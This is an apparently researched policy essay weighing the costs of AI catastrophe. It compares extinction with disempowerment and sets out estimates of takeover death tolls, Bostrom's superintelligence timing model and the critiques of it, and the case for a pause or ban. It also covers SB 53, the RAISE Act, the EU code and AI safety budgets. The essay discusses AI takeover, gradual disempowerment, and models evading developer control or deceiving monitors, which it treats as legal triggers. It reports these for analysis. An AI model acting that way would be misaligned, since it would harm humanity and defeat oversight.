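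If RAND is right, a ministry that counts only people alive today has little to revise, because by that count extinction is only slightly worse than the death of 99 per cent of them. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, put the deaths of all humans and of almost all humans in a single category, and regard both as possible but avoidable. That grouping makes sense for this ministry.

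A ministry that sets *F* at 1,000 has to revise its estimate much more, but only if the survivors recover. If an AI catastrophe with a 1 per cent risk would kill everybody, the expected loss is ten times the value of everyone now alive. If it would kill 99 per cent and the survivors would certainly rebuild, the expected loss falls a thousandfold, to about a hundredth of that value. If there is a 10 per cent chance that they would never rebuild, the expected loss is about equal to the value of everyone now alive. Doubting extinction would then cut this ministry's estimate by nine-tenths, but the estimate would still be a hundred times the other ministry's.

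The contents of the safety budget would change too. A refuge adds little if enough people would survive outside it, while seeds, tools and knowledge that survivors could use become more valuable.

The strongest reply to RAND comes from *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025), which argues that an AI could take power by killing a tiny fraction of the population, then cause extinction at its own pace. Its example is the Netherlands, a country of 9 million that surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. This shows that conquest doesn't require mass death, but not that an AI could achieve it. The Dutch were freed five years later because there were armies outside the occupied countries, whereas an AI that controlled every country would leave no outside army to liberate them.

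### Losing control without mass death

If an AI took over the United States with the same death rate as in 1940, about 43,000 Americans would die. At $14.2 million per life, the loss would be about $620 billion, one eight-thousandth of the loss if every American died. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would count a 1 per cent risk of such a takeover as an expected loss of about $6 billion, and a 1 per cent risk of extinction as one of $48 trillion. Yet a longtermist who thinks humanity's potential depends on people directing their own future might regard the two outcomes as almost equally bad.

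Disempowerment may begin without a violent event. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual route in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems, until they can no longer replace those systems. Handing over decisions is not disempowerment if people can still take them back. The danger is that people lose this power without noticing, and a ministry that tracks only death rates and incomes would miss the loss too.

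Specialists also have trouble measuring human disempowerment. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) grade losses of control over AI by how severe and how lasting they are, using economic damage as a proxy for severity. They set disempowerment aside as too uncertain, and their most serious category covers events that end in extinction. Economic damage would be a particularly misleading measure of what people had lost if an AI-run economy made them richer.

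A ministry could still include disempowerment when setting a safety budget, because living people would presumably pay to avoid it. If a permanent loss of control were as bad for each person as losing a tenth of their remaining life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of it would be worth $4.8 trillion to Americans, even if it killed nobody. But the one-tenth figure is invented, and the official guidance on valuing deaths provides no figure to replace it.

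### From existential risk to expected deaths

It is a mistake to leave disempowerment out of an analysis or to count it as death. Disempowerment may be the larger part of published estimates of existential risk. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) looked for precedents for superhuman AI, such as the effects of human intelligence and of corporations. Depending on how he combined them, the average probability that AI causes human extinction by 2070 was between 0.03 and 4 per cent. The average for AI gaining control of the resources that humans now hold was between 16 and 26 per cent. Treating the second range as a risk of death would overstate the danger to life unless nearly every takeover killed nearly everyone.

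Estimates of how many people an AI takeover would kill vary widely. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive at the time on average, and that it would have about a 25 per cent chance of causing literal extinction. His count of deaths includes anyone the AI changes beyond recognition without their consent. He expects most of the deaths to come from the AI's rapid industrial expansion or the struggle for power. But keeping people alive would take a tiny share of the AI's resources, so even a slight preference for their survival might save many of them.

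John Clark Levin expects AI to kill either few people or nearly everyone, because people would fight back and an AI strong enough to defeat them would seldom stop before killing almost all of them. He gives a 29 per cent chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny captive remnant, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. From this he calculates that a takeover would kill 89 per cent of people on average. That figure follows if only the first two outcomes count as takeovers and the second kills about half of humanity. A takeover that killed nobody would fall within the 63 per cent, and including it would lower the average.

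The table applies these guesses to Ord's 10 per cent existential risk from AI, on the assumption that all of it consists of takeovers.

| Source of the estimate | Average share of people killed in a takeover | Expected share killed at a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley's minimum | 56% | 5.6% |
| Redwood Research | 50% | 5.0% |
| Levin | 89% | 8.9% |
| Takeover without deaths | 0% | 0% |

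Shulman and Thornley treat Ord's whole figure for AI risk as a risk of mass death, which overstates the danger if some takeovers kill few people. They also assume that a catastrophe kills five-ninths of the population, which understates the danger from takeovers that kill everyone. On Greenblatt's numbers, the two errors nearly cancel, and the benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe falls by only a tenth.

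Greenblatt doubts that the death toll should change anyone's plans much, since people would lose control of the future whether 25 or 90 per cent of them died. That is reasonable for someone who cares mainly about the long term. For a ministry that counts deaths, lowering the expected toll from 90 to 25 per cent cuts the benefit of every safety measure by more than two-thirds. The $10 billion programme would still be easy to justify. If the risk of takeover this decade is 1 per cent and a quarter of people would die, the programme would have to remove about 1/580 of that risk to justify its cost. A budget of $100 billion a year would have to remove about a sixth of it.

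The death toll also affects which measures the ministry should fund. Greenblatt points out that failed takeover attempts could kill many people, and that some measures could prevent those deaths without stopping a later takeover. A ministry that counts only people alive today would value such measures highly, while a longtermist would place little value on them unless they also gave people more time to prevent the takeover itself.

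## How the distinction changes the case for delaying advanced AI

Unlike spending on AI safety, delaying advanced AI could lead to deaths, because people who die during the delay might have lived if AI had come sooner, cured diseases and slowed ageing. About 62 million people die each year. If AI would have saved them all, a one-year delay would lead to as many expected deaths as a 0.78 per cent chance of killing everyone. The $10 billion safety programme described earlier had to lower the probability of catastrophe by only about 1 in 130,000 to justify its cost. A one-year delay would have to lower it by more than a thousand times as much.

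A ministry that counts only people alive today may therefore have good reason both to spend on safety and to want AI soon. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to work out how soon. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in nearly every kind of thinking, to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. His earlier work helped to found longtermism, but this paper considers only the interests of existing people. Bostrom leaves the impersonal view for later work and states that the analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

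### The risk at which launching breaks even

Bostrom first considers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk of failure is below this level:

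**Break-even risk = years gained by success ÷ (years gained by success + years lost by failure)**

Success adds 1,360 years and failure takes away 40, so the break-even risk is 1,360 ÷ 1,400, or 97 per cent. If medical gains raise remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk is 20 ÷ 60, or 33 per cent. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the break-even risks rise to 99 and 67 per cent.

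The 97 per cent figure depends on giving a year of life in the year 3000 the same weight as one next year. Bostrom's equations also give the break-even risk when people discount later years:

| Life expectancy after success | No discounting | 3% a year | 7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 44% | 26% |
| 60 years | 33% | 15% | 9% |

At a discount rate of 3 per cent, 1,400 years of life are worth less than twice as much as 40. This is one of the two rates that American agencies use to assess regulations, although Bostrom intends to discount only for impatience. Someone who applied either rate to this choice would still accept a considerable risk, but far less than 97 per cent.

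### When failure leaves survivors

These thresholds apply if failure kills everyone. If it kills half of humanity and the survivors keep their 40 years, the average loss is 20 years instead of 40. With a gain of 20 years from success, the break-even risk is 20 ÷ (20 + 20), or 50 per cent. The next table varies the share killed. Its last column also counts the value of the future, with *F* at 1,000 and any survivors fully recovering. In that column, the alternative to launching is to wait until AI is safe, so later generations get its benefits either way.

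| Share of humanity killed by failure | Success gives 1,400 years | Success gives 60 years | Success gives 60 years, *F* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.7% | 83% | 83% |
| 50% | 98.6% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 97.4% | 36% | 36% |
| 99% | 97.2% | 34% | 34% |
| 100% | 97.1% | 33% | 0.05% |

If only living people count, the highest acceptable risk falls gradually as the death toll rises, with no sudden drop at extinction. A ministry that would refuse to launch at a 40 per cent risk of killing everyone would also refuse at a 40 per cent risk of killing 90 per cent of people. For a ministry that also values the future, the acceptable risk drops from about 1 in 3 when 99 per cent would die to 1 in 2,000 when everyone would. Even with an *F* of 1, it drops to 1 in 5.

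Bostrom mentions another way to allow for survivors, which is to read the risk as the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, people who survive a failed launch still get the longer lives, so if failure kills half of humanity, the break-even risk of failure in the 60-year case is 67 per cent. He adds that people might accept even a 100 per cent chance of launching a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with human interests, because it might not kill everyone. This shows how much a count of life-years leaves out, since it would treat an AI that took permanent control as a success if people lived 60 more years instead of 40.

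### How long to wait

Few people propose never building superintelligence, and a temporary delay may make it much safer. In Bostrom's next model, the risk of a failed launch falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances, while people keep dying of other causes.

Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, so waiting a year removes 2 percentage points. Bostrom also assumes everyone has a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year before the launch, which corresponds to an average of 40 remaining years. Someone who dies before the launch loses the long life only if the launch would have succeeded, which is 80 per cent likely. The loss from waiting is therefore also about 2 percentage points, so people should launch almost immediately.

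The exact formula for the best delay is:

**t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]**

Here *p₀* is the initial risk, *r* is the rate at which it falls, and *m₀* and *m₁* are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, launching at once is best.

Bostrom then adds three refinements in turn. He discounts later years at 3 per cent, makes life after a successful launch twice as good, and counts each extra year for less as a life gets longer. With the last refinement, doubling a person's discounted, quality-adjusted years makes their life only about 67 per cent more valuable. The table gives his results when the risk falls by 10 per cent a year.

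| | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Discounting added | no delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Better quality of life added | no delay | no delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Diminishing value of years added | no delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

In the last row, people who face an initial risk of 20 per cent or more launch when the chance that everyone dies is still roughly 20 per cent. With faster safety research, the risk at launch can be much lower. If the risk halves every year, an initial risk of 50 per cent justifies a wait of 3.6 years, by which time the risk is about 4 per cent. Very slow research can also shorten the wait, because people gain little by waiting. But with discounting and no improvement in the quality of life, a 50 per cent risk that falls by only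 1 per cent a year justifies a delay of 29 years.

The model assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which gives the right average lifespan but greatly overstates how many people die during a short delay. Sixty-two million people die each year, less than 0.8 per cent of the world's population. Most people are young or middle-aged, and most of their deaths are decades away.

If people count only years of life and the death rate rises realistically as today's population ages, the best delay at an initial risk of 20 per cent is about ten years instead of eight months. The risk at launch would be about 7 per cent instead of 19. The correction matters less when life after the launch would be twice as good and people discount at 3 per cent, because waiting then also postpones the better life. The best delay is then about two years, whereas Bostrom's table gives no delay. Counting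 only living people can still favour speed, but it supports a longer wait than he calculated.

### Speeding up first and pausing later

A delay may also improve safety more at one time than at another. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers build a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely, because they can then test the real system and use it to help with the research. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for the first few months, 25 per cent for the following year, 5 per cent for the next five years and 2 per cent after that.

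If such a system existed today, the best pause in this scenario would be about four months for an initial risk of 5 per cent, 1.3 years for 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years for 80 per cent. Each pause ends exactly when one of the assumed periods of faster progress ends. If the system were instead five years away, with an initial risk of 20 or 50 per cent, and people could bring it forward, they should do so and then pause before releasing it, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause would last 1.3 years, and the release would come 3.7 years earlier than it otherwise would have.

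The advice to hurry depends on this burst of safety research, and Bostrom's rates for it are illustrative. The advice also matters less if the technology is already close. If AI that can replace the best human researchers arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, hurrying would save little time. The practical question is then how long developers should pause once they have it. On Bostrom's figures, some pause is better than none at any initial risk of 5 per cent or more.

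Bostrom also replaces the fixed pause with a rule based on safety tests, under which developers launch early if a system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. In the scenario above, if developers do not know the initial risk, tests lengthen the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another, where safety research speeds up in later years, tests shorten the average pause by two years and raise the risk slightly. People benefit in both scenarios, but only if decision-makers are willing to let a failed test stop the launch.

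### Waiting for the sake of later generations

On an impersonal view, deaths during a delay are a much smaller part of the harm, because later generations can still enjoy what AI makes possible. If humanity would otherwise last a billion years at a constant yearly value, postponing all of that value by 10 million years loses 1 per cent of it. Such a delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. Bostrom argued similarly in 2003 that very long delays can be best on an impersonal view if they make extinction less likely.

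Waiting is still risky on this view, because something else could destroy humanity first. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs that continuing danger against the one-off danger of launching superintelligence, which could protect people from other threats if it worked. Ord's estimates imply that risks other than AI have about a 7 per cent chance of ending humanity's prospects this century, or 0.07 per cent a year. If superintelligence would remove those risks, that rate replaces the individual death rate in the timing calculation. With an initial AI risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 32 years, and the AI risk at launch is 0.7 per cent.

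Binder found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could, surprisingly easily, be rational for humanity. The impersonal view therefore does not require perfect safety, particularly for someone who thinks other dangers are large or safety research is slow. Binder also warns that it is rational for selfish actors to accept greater risks than humanity as a whole should. Better safety techniques may then fail to reduce existential risk, because these actors may respond by launching sooner.

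Even modest concern for future generations changes Bostrom's results. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated its simplest timing model for people willing to give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for those generations. At an initial risk of 20 per cent and yearly progress of 10 per cent, the optimal delay grows from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, which is still 25 times what people have now, so they would keep most of the gain. In the 60-year case, a 10 per cent sacrifice would take a much larger share of it.

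### When the benefit is wealth

Longer lives are one possible benefit of AI, but economists have paid more attention to faster growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones modelled a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but could cause extinction in any year. As Bostrom notes, that decision depends heavily on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. The planner accepts far more total risk if AI also lowers the death rate.

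A simpler gamble shows why. Suppose AI either kills everyone or immediately makes them ten times as rich. A year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption, as Jones's usual figure of $10 million per life implies for someone with 40 years left. The table gives the highest risk people would accept. Higher risk aversion means the value of extra consumption falls faster as people get richer.

| | Ten times as rich | A hundred times as rich | Ten times as rich and twice the lifespan |
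|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion of 1 | 34% | 51% | 67% |
| Risk aversion of 2 | 17% | 18% | 58% |

With a risk aversion of 2, even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of only 18 per cent, because people who already have food, housing and holidays gain little from more money. In the example, extra years of life do not lose value in this way, since each year brings its own consumption. People who doubt the medical benefits of AI should therefore accept much less risk than people who doubt only that it will make them rich.

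Growiec and Prettner reach far lower figures for the risk accepted by the planner in their analysis of safety spending. The planner chooses between ordinary growth of 1.75 per cent a year and growth of 30 per cent under AI, which may kill everyone at the start. At a discount rate of 3 per cent and a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner accepts a risk of at most 0.28 per cent. With a risk aversion of 1, the planner accepts up to 45 per cent. The table in their April 2026 paper gives the lower figure as a probability of 0.0028, but the text misprints it as 0.0028 per cent.

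The planner is similarly cautious about a later catastrophe. If extinction were certain to follow a known number of years after AI took over, the planner with a risk aversion of 1.5 would accept the bargain only if that number were at least 196. With a risk aversion of 1, the planner would need only 42 years.

The 0.28 per cent figure is so low largely because of an implausible assumption about how well off people already are. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and their results match a present level of about 47,000 times that minimum. That number seems to come from dividing annual income in dollars by a survival minimum of one dollar a year. At a risk aversion of 1.5, people at that level are already within half a per cent of the most satisfaction money could bring, so faster growth would barely benefit them.

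The same assumption makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, which values the remaining life of an American with 40 years left at nearly $1 billion. If that value is replaced with Jones's $10 million, the same equations give a tolerable risk of about 20 per cent. The Department of Transportation's $14.2 million gives about 15 per cent. Many people would still refuse risks this large, but they are 50 to 70 times the published figure.

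Growiec and Prettner leave out medical advances from AI, the main benefit in Bostrom's calculation. Their planner values an endless future, but a 3 per cent discount rate removes most of its value. Most of the gap between their 0.28 per cent and Bostrom's 97 per cent therefore comes from different assumptions about medicine, discounting and the value of money rather than from extinction.

### Objections from people alive today

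Some of Bostrom's critics dispute his account of living people's interests. On LessWrong, several commented that he assumes the medical benefits instead of estimating how likely they are. One asked why he models the speed of safety research in detail but gives no probability that medicine will greatly extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom never says how likely this is, but he does calculate how it would affect the best pause. If death rates had already fallen to those of healthy 20-year-olds, the best pause in the scenario above would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years, at an initial risk of 50 per cent and with discounting at 3 per cent.

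In reply, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, and said that such progress has been slow so far. He also said he chose the 1,400-year figure somewhat arbitrarily, to answer people who claim that even a fairly low AI risk must shorten our lives. The figure does answer that claim, but someone who thinks there is only a 1 in 10 chance that superintelligence would add 20 years should use an average gain of 2 years, which lowers the break-even risk from 33 per cent to about 5 per cent.

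The same arithmetic applies if only a tenth of people receive the treatments. Another commenter imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would live for 1,400 years, which would raise average life expectancy by about four and a half hours and make the break-even risk roughly 1 in 80,000. Bostrom does discuss distribution, but mainly between people who would benefit from an early launch and those who would benefit from a later one. A gain of 20 years would justify a risk of death of up to 71 per cent for someone with 8 years left, but only 25 per cent for someone with 60. He argues that giving priority to the worst off shortens the best delay, since the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait, but this argument works only if the treatments reach them.

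People also care about more than their own remaining years. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people want their children to live happily and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting but concern for elderly parents favours speed, so the two may roughly cancel out. He thought a wish for the world to survive belonged in the impersonal analysis he had set aside.

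That answer wrongly excludes a living person's wish for humanity to continue. This wish is a preference of someone who already exists, so a calculation for living people should include it, for instance through the altruistic willingness to pay described earlier.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that aligned superintelligence would probably extend life radically, but objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He argues that developers should have the informed agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a gamble. He suspects that most people, if asked what risk of dying in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would reject the question outright.

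Kulveit also objected that the patient in the surgery comparison gets no say. Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the odds. This defends the calculation but leaves open who should act on it. Growiec and Prettner think a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably decide, and that such people may be unusually willing to risk everyone's lives. The demand for consent does not depend on extinction, because a gamble that might kill half of humanity needs consent for the same reason.

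One commenter pointed out that Bostrom's simple model treats a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone like the certain death of 97 per cent of people, with the remaining 3 per cent living for 1,400 years. Most people would find it monstrous to accept the certain deaths, and anyone who values the future should think the gamble is even worse, since it would probably leave no survivors. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, and was not meant to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. He added that killing a randomly chosen part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected number of deaths is the same.

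Häggström and Kulveit both fear that readers will ignore such qualifications and use the paper to support a race to superintelligence. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. He told his critics that he does not consider the person-affecting view correct on its own, but thinks it may deserve some weight alongside others. The paper's conclusion does little to prevent the misreading, because it calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" without repeating that the analogy holds under only one moral view.

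### What a ban would need

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They regard death from superintelligence as almost certain. As Bostrom reads them, they propose a treaty with no end date but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

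Yudkowsky and Soares's case for protecting people alive today does not require AI to kill everyone, although they titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If a successful launch would give people 60 more years of life and a permanent ban would give them 40, the ban is better for them than an immediate launch whenever the risk of killing everyone exceeds 33 per cent, or the risk of killing 99 per cent of them exceeds 34 per cent. At the near-certainty they claim, it makes little difference to living people whether a few million survive.

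But a high risk alone does not justify delay if the possible benefits are enormous. In Bostrom's model, with 1,400 years at stake, no discounting and no progress on safety, immediate launch is best even at a risk of 95 per cent. A 3 per cent discount rate reverses that result, and so does the prospect of progress on safety. If the risk starts at 95 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay without discounting is 15.5 years. If it falls by only 1 per cent a year, the best delay is about 31 years, although a misprint in Bostrom's table gives 14.3. Both delays are long, but they would end within the lifetimes of many people now alive.

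Other advocates argue that even a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone would justify an indefinite ban. That is much harder to defend if only people now alive count. With realistic death rates, 1,400 years at stake and safety progress of 10 per cent a year, the best delay is about four years if the risk starts at 10 per cent. An indefinite ban would be justified only if the medical benefits of AI were small, the future were heavily discounted, or there were a strong objection to imposing the risk without consent. On an impersonal view, the same starting risk and rate of progress would justify a delay of about 25 years, and slower progress could justify a longer one.

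Every version of the case also depends on the ban working. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might think it pointless and refuse another when it mattered. Research might move to secret or military programmes, or to countries that care less about safety. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI could advance suddenly once the pause ended. Enforcement could give governments dangerous powers, and a temporary pause could become permanent.

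One commenter answered that most of these describe failed pauses, and that a real one would also stop work on chips and algorithms. That is a fair reply to the claim that pausing cannot help. But a government cannot guarantee that a pause will succeed, so it has to consider what happens if the attempt fails. Suppose a successful pause would lower the risk by 5 percentage points and a failed one would raise it by 3. The attempt lowers the expected risk only if its chance of success is above 37.5 per cent, and the chance must be higher still to make up for the deaths during the delay.

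Bostrom is more favourable to a pause in which a leading developer uses its lead over competitors to make its system safer. Such a pause needs no new enforcement body and ends when a rival catches up. It is likely to be short, since he puts the current lead at a few months. A limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs could last longer, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. For a ministry that considers only the interests of people alive today, this longer pause could bring much of the benefit of waiting, provided the two countries used the time to make AI safer.

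## What laws, budgets and public opinion rest on

The main AI safety laws in the United States and Europe require large developers to look for dangers, publish plans and report accidents. These requirements are far milder than a ban or a long pause. The laws' definitions of serious harm start at a few dozen casualties or fewer, so legislators could vote for them without believing that AI might kill billions of people, let alone everyone.

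### How much harm the laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) calls it the first US law of its kind and notes that the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk".

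The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

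The threshold for reporting an accident is even lower. If a developer loses control of a model and one person is hurt, the developer must tell the state within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. A developer may also have to report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt.

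New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the final version aligns key definitions with California's and uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that legislators cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for later ones.

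The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with duties in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. Companies that sign must report a death within 10 days of learning that their model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, whether or not anyone dies.

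| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Harm | How many times smaller than 5 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage | About 100 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same | About 100 million |
| EU code, incident reports | Voluntary, but the duties behind it are binding | One death, or serious harm without a death | 5 billion |

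It makes sense for these thresholds to be low, because small accidents may reveal faults that could later cause large ones, and a duty to report an accident after 5 billion deaths would be useless. The American thresholds are also only minimums, so a developer that has to plan for an incident with 51 victims also has to plan for one that kills everybody. Neither state therefore needed a separate clause on extinction.

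Disempowerment fits the American definitions badly. Under SB 53, a model that evades control poses a catastrophic risk only if it could contribute to casualties or property damage on the required scale in a single incident. A gradual transfer of power to AI systems that left everyone healthy and prosperous would not qualify. The EU code covers disempowerment better because it requires every signatory to assess loss of control, along with weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

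California's politicians also justified SB 53 without appealing to the survival of humanity. The legislature's findings mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The governor's office promised both innovation and public safety in its announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

### Laws without a cost-benefit test

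No official cost-benefit analysis appears to support these thresholds. SB 53's findings contain no estimate of how many deaths the law will prevent and put no value on them. The Commission published its impact assessment for the AI Act in 2021, before the EU's legislators added the duties for general-purpose models. The code cites proportionality and the precautionary principle, which it describes as especially important where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment.

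California's two thresholds are roughly consistent with official values of life, though this may be a coincidence. Dividing $1 billion by 50 people gives $20 million per person, compared with the $14.2 million that the Department of Transportation uses. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier draft set the threshold at 100 people, which gives $10 million per person. But the law counts serious injuries as well as deaths, and its findings don't explain either number.

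The economic case for SB 53 depends on disasters much larger than those its thresholds describe. If the law cost developers $100 million a year and prevented only incidents that kill 50 people, it would have to lower the yearly probability of such an incident by 14 percentage points to be worth the cost. If it helped to prevent a catastrophe that kills five-ninths of Americans, lowering the yearly probability of that catastrophe by about 1 in 27 million would be enough.

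It is hard to establish whether such laws lower the probability at all. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), RAND researchers surveyed 24 American experts to identify promising measures, because the effectiveness of existing options "remains uncertain". Expert opinion can help a government choose between measures, but it cannot replace evidence that any of them works.

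### The federal law that mentions extinction

One American law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, refers to extinction directly. Congress passed it in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill, and it is now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. The Act defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. This is narrower than Ord's definition, which includes permanent disempowerment. The Act's definition of global catastrophic risk covers any event that would significantly harm civilisation or set it back worldwide.

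The Act required the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress within a year and every ten years after that. Each report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. It must also analyse the most worrying individual threats, with estimates "where reasonably feasible and credible", and forecast how the risk will change over the next decade.

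The Act also required the government to add a strategy to its emergency plans for meeting civilians' basic needs, such as food, water and shelter, after a catastrophe. This requirement helps only if there are survivors. *Senate Report 117-254* describes an earlier version of the bill, which would have created a committee of several agencies to study the risks and then report on whether plans to keep the government running were adequate.

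RAND wrote the first assessment for the Department of Homeland Security, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024). It covers AI, asteroids, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It gives the largest supervolcanic eruptions a yearly probability of about 1 in 15,000. According to the report, nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, and cause economic losses of hundreds of trillions of dollars.

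Willis and colleagues give no such figures for AI in their summary. They say that AI could amplify other catastrophic risks, destabilise governments and infrastructure, and possibly lead to human disempowerment. They call the likelihood "deeply uncertain" and find little evidence or rigorous modelling from which to estimate either probability or harm. In a table of ways to reduce each risk, they mark response and recovery as not applicable to AI because it is so uncertain how a catastrophe would unfold.

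Willis and colleagues have a reasonable argument for caution, since a precise-looking number can mislead. EPA later gave a similar reason for no longer putting a dollar value on the benefits of cleaner air. But Willis and colleagues did publish a range of estimates for the probability of a nuclear war this century, from negligible to more than 80 per cent. They could have done the same for AI, or calculated how large a reduction in risk would justify a given budget, which requires no forecast of the total risk.

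Britain's National Risk Register also gives no estimate of the likelihood or impact of an AI catastrophe. It scores sudden emergencies on both, but treats AI as a chronic risk and does not score it. The next American report under the 2022 Act is not due until 2033. If advanced AI arrives as soon as some forecasters expect, the US government will have made its most important decisions about it by then.

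### Public spending beside 1 per cent of GDP

For the 2026 financial year, Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) at least $55 million for research on AI and how to measure it. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill* reports that up to $10 million of this was for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* shows a request to increase CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, which Congress has not enacted.

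Britain spends more. Its science and technology ministry, DSIT, budgeted £66 million for the AI Security Institute in 2025–26 and £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That would raise the institute's annual budget by half if spread over four years, or triple it if spent in one.

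One per cent of GDP is about $310 billion in the United States and £30 billion in Britain. For CAISI, the comparison is:

**$310 billion ÷ $10 million = 31,000**

| Budget | Amount a year | Share of 1 per cent of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2026 | up to $10 million | 1/31,000 |
| CAISI, 2027 request | $28 million | 1/11,000 |
| All NIST research on AI, 2026 | at least $55 million | 1/5,600 |
| AI Security Institute, before the increase | £60 million | 1/500 |
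| AI Security Institute, with the whole increase in one year | £180 million | 1/170 |

CAISI's 2026 budget is less than the $14.2 million that the Department of Transportation would pay to prevent a single road death. That comparison understates American spending on AI safety, because other agencies also fund relevant research. But CAISI does not work only on safety, and NIST presents the planned increase in its budget as a way to speed up innovation and strengthen American dominance of the technology.

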